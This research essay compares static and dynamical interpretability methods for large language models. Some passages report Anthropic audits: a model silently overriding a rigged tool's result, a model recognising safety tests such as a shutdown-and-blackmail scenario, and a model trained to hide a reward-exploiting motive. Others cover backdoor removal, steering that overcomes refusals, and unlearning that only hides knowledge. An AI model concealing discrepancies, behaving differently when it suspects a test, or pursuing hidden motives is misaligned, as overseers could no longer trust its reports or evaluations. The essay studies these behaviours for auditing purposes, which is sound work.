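A dynamical analysis of an intervention compares outputs and also tracks the altered state through the later layers. Jaca and colleagues found that a disturbance in a small reasoning model grew quickly in the early layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that an injected vector's component along its original direction decayed exponentially, while the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed states returned towards 1. The effect of a disturbance also depends on its direction. In *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026), a transformer preserved disturbances along slowly decaying patterns in its data and suppressed those along quickly decaying ones, but an MLP did not do this.

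The choice between distance and cosine similarity can change the conclusion. Suppose a disturbance stays at length 1 and at right angles to a state whose length grows from 1 to 10. The distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states stays at 1, but their cosine similarity rises from 0.71 to 0.995, even though no layer has corrected the disturbance. Distance can also mislead, because growth of the residual stream can inflate it, and *Relevant and Irrelevant* uses cosine for that reason. Reporting both measures avoids the ambiguity. The distance between the states of two ordinary texts at the same layer gives a sense of scale, and would have shown how extreme Fernando and Guitchounts's inserted states were in Llama.

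Static methods can take similar precautions. A researcher can, for example, patch in only activations from real inputs or check how unusual the altered state is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) ran this check for steering, patching and added noise in Gemma 3. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, but this is weak evidence that they were normal, because about 95% of natural pairs at the same positions had a similarity of at least 0.997. A comparison between two neighbouring tokens is better evidence, because general damage to the computation would probably have affected both. Both had a similarity of 0.999 before patching, but patching one restored 24.3% of the model's confidence and patching the other restored none.

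Liu and Chen's results suggest that researchers should check both the patched state and the activity it causes downstream. In the two-unit example, the downstream check would reveal that setting unit 1 to zero turns on a ReLU that is otherwise off. But interventions are useful partly for breaking correlations, and staying entirely within natural states limits this. If two units always take the same value, no natural state can show which of them the output depends on.

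### When unusual states are the point

"Natural" in these experiments means similar to the states that a particular set of prompts produced. An attacker's prompt or a rare input may produce different states. Liu and Chen's planted pathways, which were inactive on every test prompt, resemble a hidden trigger that a safety researcher would want to find. Grant and colleagues also warn that nobody can test an intervention in every context, so a change that seems safe may have undiscovered effects.

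Whether an unusual state invalidates an experiment therefore depends on the claim. It weakens a claim about how the network normally produces an answer but, as Liu and Chen point out, may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction is sufficient to control behaviour. For a claim about risk, the researcher also has to show that some input can produce the state. If an attacker found an input that put the two units at (0, 3), the output would be 10, and a study limited to natural states would not have revealed this.

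## What static and dynamical methods have delivered on large models

Developers want interpretability methods to help them audit a model before release, detect errors or deception, change behaviour, and predict failures on untested inputs. For large language models, static methods have produced most of the recent results in auditing and detection, while dynamical ideas have been used in practice mainly for steering.

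### Turning an activation into text

A probe answers only the question its designer asked. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training minimizes

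|h − R(z)|²,

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The NLAs in the study explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This formula doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and it probably partly explains why NLA descriptions read like thoughts. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two models don't seem to use a hidden code.

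Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply.

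In another case, a rigged calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They then checked this account with an attribution graph, a form of circuit tracing. In the graph, the precomputed answer influenced the output more than the tool's result did.

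An NLA is static because it reads each activation separately. But the conclusions in both cases depended on when something appeared in the token sequence, and in the tool case the researchers used a method that traces influence through the network to confirm what they had read.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and in one transcript it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. An NLA description from the same transcript included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

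To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for ordinary conversations. In the destructive-coding transcripts, the model never wrote that it was being tested.

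These percentages depend heavily on the any-of-50 rule. If the descriptions were independent, a rate of 16% would require only about one description in 290 to mention an evaluation. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything. The measure changed as expected when they changed the conditions. Steering the model towards representations of being tested raised it on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. More realistic prompts gave equal or lower rates on all 11 evaluations, although some differences were within noise.

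The measure can also miss awareness that the model states outright. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it might be in a test more often than the NLA detected this awareness, and even tokens right next to such statements had descriptions that didn't mention being tested. A low NLA rate is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't recognise a test. A high rate can mislead too, because a description that names a benchmark may show only that the model recognises the format. None of these measurements establishes how much recognising a test changes behaviour.

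### Finding a hidden motive

The best evidence that NLAs help with audits comes from a test in which researchers already knew the model's hidden motive. They used invented documents to teach a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 about supposed errors in the reward model used to train it. They then trained it to exploit those errors, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide its motive. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind the odd behaviours. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help.

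The NLA never trained on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the model that had. Its output could therefore reflect what that model learned from the documents as well as the activation it was given. Giving it activations from an unmodified Haiku would help separate the two. The distinction may not matter much to an auditor, but it matters for the claim that the method reads the motive from activations. The output also varied by layer. An NLA trained on activations from just before the model's midpoint mentioned the reward model, while one trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through named only specific biases.

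The main limitation of NLAs is that they produce false details about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Their claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than specifics, or when they recur over several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that NLAs cannot currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm a model implements.

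I know of no comparable audit based on dynamical analysis.

The auditing game would be a good setting for a direct comparison, because auditors could receive either an NLA or tools for following trajectories, under the same computing budget.

### Neurons one at a time

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenges the original reason researchers turned to SAEs. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things, and that many of these neurons instead started by responding to one thing and later came to respond to related things as well. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

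In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how far down the activation range the analyst looks. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

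The companion study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and another model used it to make predictions:

- It could tell whether a passage would activate the neuron with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
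- Its token-by-token simulation of strong activations recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.
- It could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

The detection score is less impressive when strong activations are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 1% of passages, and the model is right 95% of the time both on those passages and on the rest. Only about 16% of the passages it flags would strongly activate the neuron. The descriptions are most accurate for strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

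Two other groups support the return to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from neurons are as sparse as those built from SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still respond to unrelated subjects on separate occasions. One in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when a prompt concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel.

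Their method borrows from dynamical analysis. They interpret a neuron's output with the Jacobian lens, which uses Jacobians to translate a vector inside the model into the words that vector makes the model more likely to produce. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers who treat layers as time can therefore compare a direction at layer 10 with the same direction at layer 20, even though the layers apply different updates.

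*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The work on trajectory classifiers is still the closest to a direct comparison of static and dynamical detectors, and it found that combining location with motion worked best.

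In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so a convincing explanation can still be wrong. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistical analysis showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Static methods therefore need null models as much as trajectory plots do.

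### Steering as feedback control

A steering vector is usually the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) treat this difference as the error in a control system, with layers as time steps. Ordinary steering then resembles a proportional controller, whose correction is proportional to the current error.

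A proportional controller leaves some error behind if something keeps pushing the system away from its target. Suppose each layer adds 1 to the gap e between the state and the target, and steering removes a fraction K of the gap:

e(k+1) = e(k) − K e(k) + 1.

The gap settles at 1/K, so it is 2 when K is 0.5. Raising K to 1.5 reduces the gap to 0.67 but makes the state oscillate around its final value before settling. When K is above 2, the gap grows without limit.

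Nguyen and colleagues add two terms that engineers have long used for this problem:

u(k) = K_p e(k) + K_i [e(1) + … + e(k)] + K_d [e(k) − e(k−1)].

The middle term adds up past errors, so the correction keeps changing until the error is gone. In the example above, with a starting gap of 10, K_p = 0.5 and K_i = 0.1, the gap falls past zero to about −1.1 after six layers and is within 0.1 of zero after 16. The last term reduces overshoot by responding to how fast the error changes.

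The PID steering paper tests its method on language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and on image generators. The tasks include reducing toxic output, overcoming a model's refusals and controlling image style. The paper reports that PID steering consistently outperformed existing steering methods, including plain addition of a steering vector. It acknowledges that having to choose the three gains is a limitation. A fair comparison has to tune ordinary steering vectors just as much.

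"Feedback" has a restricted meaning here because the error is averaged over training prompts, so the resulting vectors don't adjust to how the state moves on a new prompt. Plain steering is even further from feedback because it computes every layer's vector from unsteered runs, ignoring the effect of corrections at earlier layers. The theory also describes long-run behavior, whereas a model has a few dozen layers, and one of the demonstrations used a random network with 150 layers. Finlayson and colleagues' method, described earlier, responds to each token's state but had only a small advantage over steering with a tuned fixed strength.

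*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies another tool from control theory, barrier functions, which mark the edge of a safe region so that a controller can keep the state inside it. It cites related methods based on differential equations and on reachability, the study of which states a system can get to.

Static steering has had mixed results. Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) used the Jacobian lens in reverse to turn a few words into a steering vector for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. This worked well for making the model write in capitals but was brittle for behaviours that a few words cannot capture. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the edit worked about half the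 time.

Removing a hidden behaviour is harder. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a secret trigger, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction from a published probe worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers. No one has published a comparison of PID steering with neuron-based steering, or a test of either on these backdoors.

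### Inputs that nobody has tried

Static methods describe the activations that a chosen set of texts produced. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, argues that the choice of texts is therefore crucial, and that an explanation should predict behaviour in new situations better than reading the prompt does. It proposes tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, strange tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt.

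Tigges and colleagues could write new text that strongly activated a neuron, so they successfully predicted its response to new inputs, but only for one neuron at a time. Predicting that the whole model will fail requires knowing how the effects of many neurons combine, which is closer to ARC's demand for an accuracy estimate deduced from structure.

Comparing two models' weights can sometimes reveal a problem without the input that triggers it. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

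In principle, a dynamical account is well suited to predicting how a network will behave on new inputs. One such account explained why the parity network succeeds on very long sequences, but nobody has made a comparable prediction for a large language model.

### What it costs to follow a large model

Recording a trajectory takes little extra computation because the model already produces it. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B produces 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 131,000 numbers in total. Describing how nearby states would evolve takes much more computation. The Jacobian of one layer for one token has about 17 million entries, and it changes with the layer and the prompt.

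Including the influence between tokens makes the Jacobian far larger. With 1,000 tokens, the state at one layer has about 4 million numbers, and the full Jacobian has 17 trillion entries. Half are zero because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, but the remaining entries are still about a thousand times as numerous as the model's parameters. The key-value cache that attention reads from also grows with every token, so an analysis of the first 1,000 tokens does not cover the next 1,000.

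Researchers can avoid building the whole matrix. Calculating how one chosen disturbance spreads takes only about as much compute as a few ordinary passes, and repeating the calculation can find the directions in which disturbances grow fastest. This makes it practical to answer specific questions, but not to map everything the model might do.

Some static methods also need a lot of compute. At 500 tokens per activation, an NLA would have to generate 5 million tokens to describe every token of a 10,000-token transcript, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the method becomes impractical at about that scale. The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A linear probe needs only about 4,000 multiplications per token in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, so it is much better suited to constant monitoring.

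### Full understanding or useful results

How much these drawbacks matter depends on what interpretability is for. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls understanding what models are thinking and how they work "a task of overriding importance". Cammarata's essay supports this ambitious aim with the argument that researchers can study a network's parts directly.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team has shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI, with regular empirical tests of progress. Part of the argument for this shift is that sophisticated methods often fail to beat simple ones. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on the field's sense of crisis, cites AxBench, a benchmark for steering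 and concept detection on which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) performed poorly against simple baselines.

By the pragmatic standard, NLAs are worth using in audits even though some of their statements are false, and PID steering is worth testing further whether or not layers behave like a control system. Lyapunov exponents and rotation counts have not yet shown a comparable benefit. A tool that finds a hidden motive in 15% of runs still falls short of the more ambitious aim of understanding the model, because it leaves most of the model unexplained.

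Ambitious researchers also disagree about what they are looking for. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, November 2026) argues that the definition of a circuit is itself an unsolved problem. The essay began as an attempt to treat circuits as units that compete and survive during training, but its author came to think that the hard part was deciding where one circuit ends and another begins. The essay proposes working backwards from the parts that training selects together. Its author sees links between this incomplete proposal and both neuroscience and dynamical-systems inference, which works out a system's rules from its behaviour.

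Analyzing a network's dynamics might identify different circuits than examining its weights. Suppose a two-unit network follows h₁' = 0.6h₁ + 0.4h₂ and h₂' = 0.4h₁ + 0.6h₂. The sum of the two units never changes, and their difference shrinks to a fifth of its size at every step, whatever the sum is. The network therefore contains two independent processes, a lasting memory and a signal that quickly fades, and each uses both units. In a diagram of the weights, the units look like one circuit because they strongly influence each other. In a nonlinear network, the division into processes could depend on the network's state, so a definition of a circuit based on dynamics would also have to specify the states in which it holds.
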